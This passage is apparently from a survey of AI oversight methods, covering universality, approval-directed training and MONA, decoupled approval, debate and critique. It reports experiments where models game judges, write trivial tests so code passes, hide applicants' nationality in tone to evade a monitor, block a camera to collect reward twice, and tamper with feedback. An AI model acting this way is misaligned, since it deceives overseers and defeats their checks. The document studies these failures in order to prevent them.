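Such an overseer would restore the honest incentive. If it rates one output above another, a person who trusts it in this way will also expect the first to be better, even after finding out what the learner believes.

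Nobody has proved that an amplified team has this property, even in the ideal case of HCH with perfect optimisation. Christiano thought his suggestions for practical versions would need further mechanisms to be plausibly universal. He was most worried about programs that a search finds simply because they work. Such a program might fill a large table with numbers and read its prediction from one cell. The other numbers may also describe the world accurately, but the overseer has to work out what they refer to before it can learn the information they contain. Christiano hoped that finding this interpretation would not be much harder than finding the program, but called his discussion of it speculative.

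The definition also doesn't settle which ways of ascribing beliefs are reasonable. It depends on who is doing the trusting, so a company's engineers might find an overseer universal when its users would not. It also describes trust rather than truth, and a person can trust an overseer whose arguments are convincing but wrong.

Universality also conflicts with security. An overseer limited to short messages loses some of what people know, so it cannot be universal from the point of view of someone who has that knowledge.

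### Comparing two outputs

Even a well-informed overseer will find it hard to put a number on how good something is. Christiano gives the example of deciding whether Alice should have a cup of coffee by estimating how happy she would be in a year with and without it, then subtracting. The errors in the two estimates would be much larger than any effect of the coffee.

He suggests asking which of two actions is better and by how much. The overseer's answer is a number C(a, a′), which is positive if a is better than a′, and it must satisfy

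C(a, a′) = −C(a′, a)

Two learners, or two copies of the same learner, propose actions a and a′. The first receives a score of C(a, a′) and the second receives C(a′, a). The two scores always add up to zero.

An equilibrium of this game is a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone. Because the game is the same from both sides, neither player can have an advantage at equilibrium. A player's strategy π, which may choose among several actions at random, therefore satisfies

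average of C(a, b) over actions a drawn from π ≥ 0, for every action b

If some action b beat π on average, the other player would switch to it.

This holds even if the overseer's preferences are inconsistent. Suppose it prefers trams to buses, buses to cycle lanes, and cycle lanes to trams, by the same margin each time. No plan beats both of the others, and at equilibrium each player proposes each plan a third of the time. No player would propose a fourth plan that loses to all three. As Christiano puts it, the agent at least avoids anything unambiguously worse than another option it could think of.

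The guarantee is about C, the overseer's opinion. If the overseer prefers a copied picture to an original, the player who copies wins. If both players flatter the overseer, neither gains an advantage, but the first to stop will lose. When Kenton and colleagues showed their judge two solutions at once, the model learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge saw one at a time. The judge's preferences depended on things other than which answer was correct.

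### Attacks found by training

To defend against a learner that tries to trick its overseer, Christiano proposes letting the overseer inspect an output before anyone acts on it. The overseer should be smarter than the learner and able to see partly how the learner chose the output. It could then notice a plan to exploit one of its own weaknesses and examine that weakness more carefully.

A reader objected that there may be no plan to notice. The learner might be thinking about something unrelated, in a way that happens to trigger a flaw in the overseer's judgement. The output gets a high rating, so training reinforces that way of thinking. The training process finds the flaw without the learner reasoning about deceiving anyone.

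This is a serious objection because the argument from iterated expectations concerns what a learner can predict, while training responds to the ratings the overseer actually gives. Shapira and colleagues show that a few very highly rated responses can reverse the effect of training as optimization gets stronger. Suppose a model starts by agreeing with a user's mistake half the time. Correcting the user always earns 0.5. Agreeing earns 1 in the one case out of a hundred where it fools the overseer, and 0 otherwise.

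| Strength of training, β | How often the model agrees with the mistake |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 5 | 17% |
| 10 | 60% |
| 20 | More than 99% |

Light training appears to succeed because answers that correct the user get much higher ratings on average. With heavier training, the learner finds the one answer in a hundred that manipulates the overseer into rating it highly.

In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano accepts that a search through enough programs may find one that tricks the overseer. He responds by treating the whole search as the program the overseer has to dominate. If training has in effect found a phrase that earns undeserved ratings, the overseer should also know that it does. This closes the gap in the definition but makes the property much harder to achieve, because a training run involves far more computation than one answer from the finished learner.

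In reply to this objection, another researcher argued that training changes a model slowly. An attack would take many updates to develop, so there should always be an earlier model whose amplified team can examine the current one. If the team finds a problem, developers can go back to just before it appeared and train differently from there. To find that point among a million saved versions, they could check the middle one, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on, which would take about 20 inspections.

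This requires the team to recognise an attack when it sees one, which the researcher called the hard part and still very open. It also requires that training cannot reach a successful attack by a path on which everything looks acceptable. The reader doubted that training would always be slow and gradual, and pointed out that early on the overseer is not very capable either. The researcher expected people to rely on tools for inspecting networks at that stage, while the models were still simple enough to understand.

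Recent experiments give some idea of how quickly flaws turn up. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking*, trained small language models on primary-school mathematics problems and rewarded them when a judge model thought their answers were correct. Nearly all the judges were at least as large as the learner. These are the results for a learner with half a billion parameters and three judges from the same family:

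| Size of judge | Test answers the judge accepted, before and after training | Test answers that were correct, before and after | Wrong training answers the judge accepted, early and late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% | 45% → 99% |
| 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% | 27% → 86% |
| 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% | 16% → 47% |

A better judge helped a great deal, but even one about 15 times the size of the learner ended up accepting nearly half of the wrong answers. The small learner also did not clearly improve when Wang rewarded it for correct answers, so the judges may not be the reason it made no progress. They did cause the collapse to 9%, which did not happen when correct answers were rewarded. A learner three times as large gained about five percentage points when rewarded for correct answers, but did not clearly improve with any judge.

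In the 12 combinations of learner and judge, it took between 13 and 49 updates on average before the judge was accepting 30% of the wrong answers it would originally have rejected. Each update used 64 answers, so the learners needed only about 800 to 3,200 attempts. Someone checking every five updates would have checked at least twice before that point, which gives some support to the argument from gradual training. But the flaw was often already present in a mild form, and training made the learner use it more.

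An inspector might not have found anything suspicious in the learner's reasoning. In one answer, the learner correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41, which looks like an ordinary slip. The 7-billion-parameter judge had the whole calculation and still accepted the answer, so training rewarded the error.

An amplified overseer could catch this one by asking a copy to add the three numbers. The impersonations that Kenton and colleagues found would also be easy for a person to spot. In both experiments, the judge stayed the same throughout training and did not split the question, so the results show how quickly a fixed overseer can fail, but not whether one that improves every round could keep up. To keep up, an amplified overseer would have to find each new flaw about as fast as training does.

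Developers can also limit how far training searches. Christiano mentions keeping the learner close to one that imitates the overseer, for example by quantilising, which means taking many outputs from the imitator and picking at random among the best-rated 1%. No output can then become more than a hundred times as likely as it was for the imitator. If the imitator would produce a successful attack once in a million outputs, the new learner will produce one at most once in 10,000. The same limit applies to equally rare brilliant answers, so developers give up some of the advantage that led them to choose ratings.

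## Rewarding single steps by the overseer's approval

Training can teach a learner more ways to exploit its overseer when the learner takes many actions in a row. An early action can disable a check, and a later one can earn a reward that the check would have prevented. One remedy is to stop later rewards from reinforcing earlier actions. The overseer instead gives each action an approval rating in advance, based on the consequences it expects. Christiano's imaginary machine Arthur, who seeks Hugh's approval for each action, is an approval-directed agent.

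### Letting the present overseer judge

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, explains the appeal of this design in *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018). A system that acts to increase its future reward can gain by tampering with whatever supplies the reward, which researchers call wireheading. If a program computes the reward, for example, the system could rewrite the program to output a huge number. Developers can prevent this by having the system score each plan with the current program. A plan to rewrite the program then scores badly because it achieves nothing the current program rewards. Demski calls this the easy problem of wireheading.

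The hard problem comes up when the score depends on what a person thinks, because the system can then gain by changing the person's mind. The approval-directed solution has the same form as the easy one:

| What the system seeks | A plan that pays off later | What happens if the present judge scores the plan |
|---|---|---|
| A high number from a program | Rewrite the program | The unaltered program gives it a low score |
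| A high rating from a person | Deceive or manipulate the person | The person, whom nobody has deceived yet, gives it a low rating |

A researcher who retold this comparison in 2026 saw the same pattern in human pride. In the researcher's example, Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex would love Hugh's praise and might get it by tricking Hugh into thinking Alex is honest. But when Alex considers the trick, he imagines what Hugh would think of it now, and the idea repels him.

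Christiano also expected approval to work as a reward even if the system somewhat misunderstood it. A system needs only a vague idea of people to work out that its user would disapprove of a plan to kill or manipulate them. A system with a slightly wrong idea of approval should still ask the user what to do, so the user can correct it.

However, this protection is limited by Hugh's understanding. He will reject a plan to manipulate him only if he recognizes the manipulation, and a single action can still mislead him while he is rating it.

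### A two-step example

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned approval into a training method at Google DeepMind. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". When ordinary reinforcement learning trains the first of several actions, it tries to increase the expected value of

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the immediate reward, r₂ is the reward at the next step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. MONA tries to increase only

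r₁ + A₁

where A₁ is the overseer's approval of the first action. The optimisation is myopic because it ignores r₂ and everything after it. The approval is not, because the overseer may think as far ahead as it likes.

Suppose an AI agent manages the budget for a tram line. At step one, it can leave an automatic invoice check running or switch it off. At step two, it reports the costs. An honest report earns 0.6. A report that hides an overrun earns 1.0 if the check is off and nothing if it is on. Neither action at step one earns an immediate reward. The overseer doesn't suspect fraud but sees no good reason to switch off the check, so it gives that action slightly lower approval than leaving the check on.

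| First action | Approval | Best reward at step two | Total for ordinary training (γ = 1) | Score for the first action under MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the check on | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Switch it off | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.3 |

Ordinary training and MONA use the same ratings, but ordinary training favours switching off the check. MONA favours leaving it on, even if the overseer never discovers the fraud.

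In a causal influence diagram of MONA, arrows lead from switching off the check to the reward at step two, but no arrow leads from that reward to the first action's score. Farquhar and colleagues use the missing arrow to prove that the agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. The agent still has an incentive to influence the approval of its current action.

MONA would not stop the fraud if the check broke down by itself, because hiding the overrun would then be rewarded within a single step. It also doesn't discourage switching off the check if the overseer approves of both first actions equally. Daniel Filan raised a similar case with David Lindner, who helped develop the method, in episode 43 of Filan's podcast (2025). Lindner agreed that the choice would then depend on the model's existing habits. But he expects most overseers to find the groundwork for a long deception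 odd and to approve of it at least slightly less than ordinary work.

### Tests, loans and a blocked camera

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings. Both methods received the same step-by-step rewards, so the only difference was whether rewards at the end of a task reinforced earlier steps. Two of the settings used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, on two-step tasks.

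In the first setting, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A fixed model rated whether each test was valid and correct, but its instructions did not mention whether the tests covered the whole problem. The reward for the code depended mainly on how many tests it passed, with a small penalty for length.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained model answered a sorting problem by writing the same test ten times. The test used the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already sorted, and the model's code returned the list unchanged. The MONA model used Python's sorting function. Ordinary training led to higher reward, but MONA's code did better on held-out tests.

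The second setting involved decisions on invented loan applications. The model first summarised an application, and a monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. It then accepted or rejected the application after reading only the summary. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one lost 1. The researchers built the data so that an applicant's income and expenses pointed to the correct decision 70% of the time, while nationality always did. A model that ignored nationality could therefore average at most

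0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.4

MONA reached roughly this score, and ordinary training exceeded it, although the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. When the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, the ordinarily trained model's score dropped sharply, which showed that its decisions depended on nationality.

The model was hiding the information in its tone. It described the finances of a Welsh teacher who earned $355 a year more than she spent favourably, but for an English teacher with identical finances, it warned that the margin needed careful consideration. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still hid it. They think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training, so the monitor may not have caused the concealment.

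The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the task when it detects a box going in. An agent that first blocks the camera with a box can push in two and collect the reward twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reran a simple version of this experiment and also reported figures from the original researchers' data for their neural-network version. In that data, the agent with ordinary training exploited the camera 91.5% of the time and did the task as intended 7.7% of the time. With MONA and perfect approval, it never exploited the camera and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

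Farquhar and colleagues tested whether MONA had merely kept the agent from ever trying the trick. They started with an agent that always blocked the camera, and MONA trained it to stop in about as many steps as it took to teach the task from scratch.

The researchers also varied the training horizon, the number of future steps that training took into account. A longer horizon made the agent more likely to block the camera, but helped when the approval was noisy. If blocking the camera took more boxes, the horizon could safely be longer. In a real task, developers would not know how many steps the shortest harmful strategy takes, so they would have to guess cautiously.

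These results are good evidence that MONA removes the incentive it targets, but the researchers built the opportunities to cheat into all three settings. In the programming task, they also told the model to act as a bad programmer so it would have room to improve, and they believe this affected what it tried during training. Lindner told Filan that they had hoped for much more realistic demonstrations, but that language models were not yet good enough at exploring such tasks when the project began.

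The researchers left another experiment out of their main results because it was inconclusive. They expected ordinary training to teach two agents, bidding against each other in a series of auctions, to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this, sometimes signalling through the size of their opening bids. But they always went back to bidding up to their limits, as they did under MONA, so there was no lasting collusion for MONA to prevent.

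### Approval that depends on what happens

MONA loses its protection if the overseer bases approval on observed outcomes. In a variant of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues based approval of each summary on the decision that a separate, fixed model made after reading it. Training still optimized only one step at a time, but the agent quickly learned to slant its summaries so that the second model's decisions depended on nationality, even though the summaries did not state it.

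Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of producing approval by how much they depend on outcomes. In the safest method, the overseer asks whether the action would help if the overseer had to finish the task. This rules out any plan the overseer could not carry out, so Farquhar and colleagues usually prefer to have the overseer predict how useful the action will be if the agent continues. The overseer could also consult a more powerful predictor, such as a prediction market, or run a simulation. In the method that depends most on outcomes, the overseer lets the whole task play out and scores each action by the result, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

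Better predictions can therefore make approval less safe. In the loan task, traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden nationality and correctly forecast a high score. The overseer would see the forecast but not the reason for it, and would approve the summary.

Developers would also need a model to supply most of the approval, since people cannot rate every action. Heath tried this in the camera task with two simple classifiers. One estimated the probability that an action belonged to the intended behaviour, and the other estimated the probability that it belonged to the exploit. Approval was the first probability minus the second. In the best run, the agent never exploited the camera, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

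That run lasted 1,536 training steps, against about a million in the original experiment, and Heath ran most configurations only once. As he points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to cheat. He also trained his classifiers on examples labelled as exploits, whereas MONA's main attraction is that the overseer does not have to recognise exploits. His experiment does not show whether learned approval can train a competent agent without bringing the exploit back.

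### Feedback on an action the agent did not take

Even one-step training can reward tampering if an action takes effect before the overseer's rating arrives. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that can press a button to raise its feedback score. Suppose the user rates useful work 1 and pressing the button 0, but pressing it adds 10 to the next recorded rating. With ordinary feedback, the agent receives 1 for the work and 10 for pressing the button.

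A person could prevent this by rating every proposed action before the agent takes it, but the agent would have to wait each time. Decoupled approval avoids the wait. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy, which is its current probabilities for choosing actions. It takes one and submits the other for a rating. Training then reinforces only the rated action.

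If the agent presses the button half the time, the average recorded ratings are:

| Action | Rating when the agent takes the action it asks about | Rating when it draws the two separately |
|---|---|---|
| Useful work | 1 | 1 + 5 = 6 |
| Press the button | 0 + 10 = 10 | 0 + 5 = 5 |

The button still corrupts the ratings, but it now raises both by the same amount, so useful work stays ahead by one point. Let k be the action the agent asks about, δ(k) the user's true approval of it, c the amount that tampering adds, and π(k) the policy's probability of choosing k. The average update is then proportional to

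E[δ(k) · ∇log π(k)] + E[c] · E[∇log π(k)]

The second term is zero because the action probabilities always add up to one. So on average, training changes the policy as it would if nobody could tamper, and the user doesn't need to know that the button exists.

This guarantee holds only if tampering affects every rating equally. If pressing the button added 10 only to ratings of button-pressing, button-pressing would average 5 and useful work would stay at 1. An assistant that persuades its user that manipulation is good would have this kind of effect. Decoupling also does not correct the user's honest mistakes, since δ(k) is whatever the user really thinks.

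Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a 3D simulation built to study tampering. Standard agents tampered with their feedback, while decoupled agents avoided tampering and still did the task well. In one version, based on Q-learning, the agent could still end up tampering unless the algorithm corrected for how often the agent asked about each action.

### Does foresight bring the errors back?

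Richard Ngo, a co-author of the decoupled-approval paper, argued in 2020 that one-step training has a high cost and no clear safety benefit. Part of his case is mathematical. Let M(s, a) be the approval of action a in situation s, and let s′ be the situation that follows. Ordinary reinforcement learning will find the same best actions if it uses the reward

R = M(s, a) − γ · max M(s′, a′)

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available next. In the tram example, leaving the check on then earns 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1 at step one, and switching it off earns 0.3 − 1.0 = −0.7. After adding the rewards from step two, the totals are 0.5 and 0.3, the same as the original approvals. The safety therefore comes from the overseer's ratings, and in principle ordinary training could use equivalent rewards.

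A defender of one-step training accepted this for perfect ratings but argued that ratings of actions and ratings of results go wrong in different ways. In one case, a boat in a racing game learned to circle and collect points instead of finishing the race. A person judging each turn of the wheel would not have approved the circling. Ngo replied that a person watching could also have changed the reward. He doubted that judging actions would be easier than judging results once a system used strategies nobody had thought of.

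He was also unconvinced by the argument from tampering. He expected an agent to find a way to tamper by chance only if developers neglected basic precautions. Otherwise, it would have to be looking for one already, and one-step training might not prevent that. The MONA experiments weaken his objection somewhat, because ordinary training did find the blocked-camera and hidden-nationality exploits. But both were easy to find, and neither required breaking into the training software.

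His most serious objection concerns manipulation. Suppose a system writes a novel one paragraph at a time, and a supervisor rates each paragraph by how much it will help the book become a bestseller. To rate the first paragraph, the supervisor has to imagine the rest of the book. If the system is going to fill the book with propaganda for AI, a supervisor who imagines it in enough detail may be persuaded by the propaganda and rate the first paragraph higher.

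A supervisor who imagines the book only vaguely is safer but less useful. Ngo compared this with building a rocket, where the supervisor must know months in advance which nuts and bolts will be needed to approve the right ones. He thought a supervisor with enough foresight to approve good engineering would usually have enough to be manipulated too.

When Filan put this objection to Lindner, Lindner agreed that a manipulative strategy could score best even under MONA. But he thought training was unlikely to find it, because each small change towards it would have to raise approval at the time. Filan then described a system that designs chemicals and happens to produce one that makes its user slightly woozy. The user expects to enjoy it and rate it well, and takes this as a reason to approve it now. Training could then make the chemical a little stronger at each step. Lindner replied only that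 he thought such cases were rare.

Filan argues that the danger arises when the overseer can foresee the high reward but not the bad method that produces it. An overseer who does not foresee the reward has no reason to approve the groundwork for it, and one who also foresees the method will reject it. For example, a business plan might set up a second company that will reliably meet its profit target by means that nobody has examined. Lindner thought such partial foresight unlikely when one person thinks a plan through, but accepted that a prediction market could produce it.

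Commentators also disagree about whether many small misjudgements could add up to a dangerous plan. One thought they rarely would, since the overseer judges each action separately. Ngo answered that the judgements are not independent, because the overseer asks each time whether the action will lead to the same final result. Ngo's answer seems right if the overseer has a persistent blind spot. Occasional lapses are less worrying under MONA, because mistakenly giving a later step a high rating does not reinforce the steps that led to it.

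### What the overseer can foresee

A learner trained on approval can learn a surprising action only if its overseer recognises the action as good on seeing it. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this limitation with move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Expert players at first thought the move might be a blunder, but it turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who could not see its value would have given it little approval, so MONA would probably not have learned it.

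Filan, who follows computer Go, thought the example was weaker than it looks. Lee and the commentators found the move strange, but they took it seriously at once. He thought some of the new openings that Go programs discovered suit the argument better, because people had to follow them for about ten moves before they saw the point. He suggested training a Go program on a strong amateur's judgement and measuring how far it surpasses the amateur. Lindner liked the idea, which would help measure how much performance is lost by training on an overseer's approval, something researchers can so far only argue about.

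Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA can outperform imitation. Suppose the overseer's approval of an action equals the total reward an expert would earn after it. A learner that always picks the best-scoring action will then do at least as well as the expert, because it matches or improves on the expert's choice at every step. In practice, people can often recognise a good idea they would not have had. Lindner said he finds it much easier to judge a research proposal than to come up with one, and he expects approval to produce research assistants better than their supervisors.

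Developers can recover more of the lost ability by approving larger steps. For example, they might rate each hour of a day's work by whether the approach is sensible, instead of rating the whole day by its result. Lindner would use the longest step in which the system could not do irreversible harm. Farquhar and colleagues still do not recommend MONA for current systems, because they expect developers to notice and fix those systems' misbehaviour. They developed it for systems whose strategies people can no longer follow.

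If one person judged each step alone, their limited foresight would hold the learner back badly, so amplification matters here. An expert working with many copies of the learner can investigate a plan's consequences much more thoroughly than the expert alone. For example, an agent planning a tram line might propose buying a strip of land years before anyone needs it. A busy overseer might see only the cost, but a team could have one copy look up how land prices changed near similar lines, another check the planned route and a third estimate the cost of waiting. If the team understands more than the learner, it can approve good plans that nobody would have thought of alone.

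Defenders of one-step training replied to Ngo that they expect the learner to become better than any person but remain weaker than the amplified team that rates it. Ngo thought amplification was worth studying but did not see why the team should ignore results. For example, the team could judge a speech better after hearing the audience's reaction than by reading the draft, and evaluation will take so many resources that any saving matters. But letting the team wait for the reaction would again reward a speech for manipulating its audience.

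If the expert asks only how much money the tram line will make, the copies in an amplified team, like the prediction market, may correctly forecast a large profit without revealing that it depends on fraud. The expert also has to ask how the plan would make money, and the copies have to be able to explain it. Otherwise, the expert has only the partial foresight that worried Filan.

The researcher who retold Demski's comparison in 2026 doubts that amplification can provide enough foresight. He imagines an AI system inventing futuristic nanotechnology that considers a plan involving "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", a made-up phrase standing for any concept the overseer has never encountered. The overseer cannot sensibly approve or reject such a plan without learning the science behind it. Such a system would also consider billions or trillions of plans, so a learned model of the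 overseer would have to judge nearly all of them, including plans unlike any the real overseer had rated.

Christiano would respond by splitting the unfamiliar idea into questions that people can understand. The sceptic doubts that this would work well enough to produce very powerful systems, partly because he thinks a system cannot learn by imitation how to keep learning new things. Yudkowsky has a similar doubt about Hessian-free optimisation, and Ought's experiments were too small to settle either doubt. The sceptic still thinks the approval idea may be worth saving, and hopes that studying human pride will suggest another way to build it. But he has no plan for doing so, and a commenter pointed out that nothing in the scheme corrects the approval a system imagines if it drifts away from what is actually good.

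## How debate, critique and recursive reward modelling change the incentives

An amplified overseer can judge a plan well only if the copies advising it report what they find. Copies that learn by imitation have little to gain by doing otherwise, because their scores do not depend on the final verdict. Two other proposals from 2018 reward the helpers differently. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and the one that persuades the judge gets the reward. Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling, in which AI assistants already trained on easier tasks help a person score the next system.

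### One report, three ways to check it

Suppose an AI system has written a 400-page report in favour of a tram line, and the city wants to check it for serious errors. The report contains one, because the forecast on page 212 counts anyone who changes trams as two passengers.

With amplification, the expert might ask a separate copy of the model about each page. The copy that reads page 212 scores best by giving the answer the amplified team would give about that page, so its score doesn't depend on whether the whole report passes. Searching harder than the team would doesn't raise its score either. The copy may also need page 90's definition of a passenger, which it will have only if the expert thinks to include it.

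In a debate, one system attacks the report and another defends it. The attacker points to page 212, and the defender replies that the figure is for journeys, so counting both trams is correct. The attacker then quotes a sentence on page 90 that uses the same figure for passengers, and the judge only has to compare two lines. Both debaters have a stake in page 212 because each wins or loses on the verdict about the report. The attacker would also gain by persuading the judge of an error that isn't there.

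Beth Barnes, who studied debate with Christiano, drew the same contrast on Filan's podcast AXRP (2021). To choose a destination by debate, two models would each propose one and then criticise the proposals, instead of assigning subtasks.

With recursive reward modelling, the city would already have trained some assistants, perhaps one that checks arithmetic and one that compares figures with their sources. A person reads their findings and scores the report, and the system that wrote it trains on the score. The assistants have finished training, so this score doesn't affect them. But their training rewarded whatever help people rated highly, so an assistant may have learned to list dozens of trivial faults because this looked thorough. If the assistants keep missing a flattering error, such as double counting, training will favour reports that contain it.

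### Why an opponent saves the judge's time

If every question splits into five and the tree has three levels of splits, running the full tree means answering all 125 leaf questions. In a debate, the defender splits the disputed claim into five subclaims, the attacker picks one to dispute, and the defender then splits that one. After the attacker has made three choices, the judge checks a single leaf. With ten levels, the tree would have nearly ten million leaves, but the debate would reach a single leaf after ten choices.

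If the original claim is false, an attacker who knows where the error is can follow the false subclaims down to something the judge can see is wrong. If the claim is true, no such path exists, and an attacker who disputes a true subclaim should lose when the judge checks it. This gives the attacker a reason to find the real error, so the judge doesn't need to know where to look.

In a programming example from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), a reviewer says that a function returns the wrong value, and the programmer traces the function step by step. The reviewer disputes one call to a software library, the programmer quotes the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the company runs a different version. The judge can look up the version number without understanding the program. *Debate is efficient with your time*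 (2026) measures the judge's work by how many bits of the transcript the judge has to inspect, and finds that very few are needed even for complex questions.

An opponent can also help with informed oversight. The two debaters are often copies of one model, so the opponent may be able to reveal which picture the learner copied, and debate rewards it for doing so.

### Errors that neither side can find

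This argument assumes that the attacker can find the false subclaim. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges and found that the attacker often could not. A dishonest debater could build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem, had no fix for it, and thought it might seriously limit both debate and amplification.

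For example, a fast test can show that a large number x is not prime without finding any of its factors. If x is the product of two huge primes, nobody knows a practical way to find them. A dishonest debater can claim that x is prime, split the possible factors into ten ranges, and say that none contains a factor. Both debaters know this is false for at least one range, but neither knows which. If the honest debater guesses a range, the dishonest one splits it into ten more, and the honest debater has to guess again. After a few rounds, the honest debater has almost certainly picked a range that contains no factor, and loses.

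The judge cannot solve this by distrusting long arguments, because an honest debater may also need one, and the attacker will find no error in that one either. If the judge sides with the defender whenever the attacker finds nothing, a dishonest debater can win with an obfuscated lie, but siding with the attacker in those cases would mean rejecting many true claims.

The same thing can happen in amplification without any dishonesty. Suppose an expert asks a different copy about each range, and each copy gives the most likely answer, which is that its range contains no factor. The team then concludes that x is prime.

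Writing out the whole argument in steps a person can check would remove the problem, but *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the full argument can be far too long to produce, even when an AI system could check a short version. Some of the researchers behind prover-estimator debate had earlier designed a protocol that requires the full argument anyway. For a program, that protocol would require documenting how and why every piece works, which would use up most of the time that debate was meant to save.

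### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the attacker's job, so that it no longer has to say where the error is. Alice, the prover, splits the claim. Bob, the estimator, only has to give sensible probabilities:

1. Alice says whether the claim is true, and Bob gives the probability p that it is.
2. Alice says whether p is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into q subclaims.
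3. Bob gives a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims. He can say, for example, that exactly one is false without saying which.
4. The program draws a combination at random using Bob's probabilities and works out whether the claim would then be true. It pays Alice if Bob's p was wrong in the direction she said.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat the process with the probability that Bob has just given it. At the lowest level, a person's judgement replaces the random draw.

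Apart from a starting payment that depends on how well Alice's first answer agrees with Bob's estimate, her reward in each round is proportional to

s · (z − p)

where z is 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 if it doesn't. Alice sets s to +1 by saying that p is too low, to −1 by saying that it is too high, and to 0 by saying that it is about right. Bob's reward is the negative of hers.

Return to the number x, and suppose that exactly one of ten ranges contains a factor. Bob says that exactly one subclaim is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Each subclaim is then 90% likely to be true, although the original claim is certainly false. Alice picks a subclaim and says that 90% is too low. If a person could settle it immediately, her average reward would be

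0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

Alice can gain only if she knows more than Bob about where the factor is. Obfuscation therefore no longer helps her, because it leaves her as ignorant as Bob.

The main theorem covers both an honest and a dishonest Alice. Let d be the number of levels, and let ρ measure how sensitive the claim is to mistakes in the subclaims. If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her split is stable enough, honesty earns her at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average, whatever Bob does. And for any strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob who limits her to

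average reward ≤ P(Alice's answer is right) / ρᵈ⁺¹ + η

where η can be made smaller by giving Bob more computation. An Alice who is often wrong therefore earns less than an honest one. It follows that, under suitable conditions, an Alice who chooses the best strategy against a Bob who will respond to it answers nearly all questions correctly.

An early version of the paper defined the stability assumption incorrectly and had an error in its main theorem. In the corrected version, a split is ρ-stable if, for every ε, the overall answer changes with probability at most ρε when each subanswer changes with probability at most ε. Suppose the claim is that most studies support a drug, and two thirds of them do. Reversing the majority requires overturning a quarter of the supporting studies, so ρ = 4. A proof with 100 essential steps is much more fragile. If exactly one step is wrong and each is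 equally likely to be the wrong one, each has only a 1% chance of being wrong but the proof certainly fails, so ρ = 100.

The number of debates needed to get a useful training signal grows with ρᵈ. With three levels, ρᵈ is 64 for arguments like the one about the drug and a million for arguments like the proof. If Alice's only argument is unstable, Bob can beat her even when she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this loss because the protocol cannot distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones. They suggest using proof-checking software for mathematics and debate for claims that rest on many pieces of evidence. This division seems sensible, but it avoids the obfuscated arguments problem for unstable arguments instead of solving it.

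The theorem also doesn't show that training will find a good Bob. The proof constructs him using correct answers that nobody has. The bound on his computation includes a factor of 8^q, where q is the number of subclaims. This factor is about a billion for ten subclaims, so the theorem is useful only when each claim is split into a few subclaims.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the protocol for the same class of questions. Bob either shows that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, and she loses, or he picks a subclaim to dispute, using probabilities calculated according to the rules. If Alice says that two thirds of papers support a claim when most do not, at least a quarter of the papers she counts as support are misrepresented or wrong, so Bob has at least a 25% chance of exposing her by picking one of her supporting papers at random.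 If she says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single mistake would reverse the majority, so Bob objects that her argument is too sensitive.

Honesty is then each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and this holds on every question rather than on average. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box that answers questions.

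With ρ = 4 and three levels, Bob has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false claim in each debate, so about 290 debates would catch it 99% of the time. Li and colleagues treat human judgements as correct by definition. But Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that every extra check also gives a true claim another chance to fail. If people wrongly rejected 1% of true subclaims at the lowest level, an honest Alice would lose at least one of those 290 debates about 95% of the time.

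### Rewarding a critic for finding flaws

Critique training is the shortest kind of debate, in which one model answers, another criticises the answer, and a judge decides. Kenton and colleagues added such a critic to the mathematics training in which a model had learned to impersonate its judge. The answering model's reward was the share of the judge's votes in favour of its solution, and the critic received the rest.

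Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7% with a critic, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded the model using the answer key. Accuracy with the critic stayed near its peak, whereas without one it fell as training went on. This stability matters more than the two extra points, because on a task without an answer key nobody would know when to stop training.

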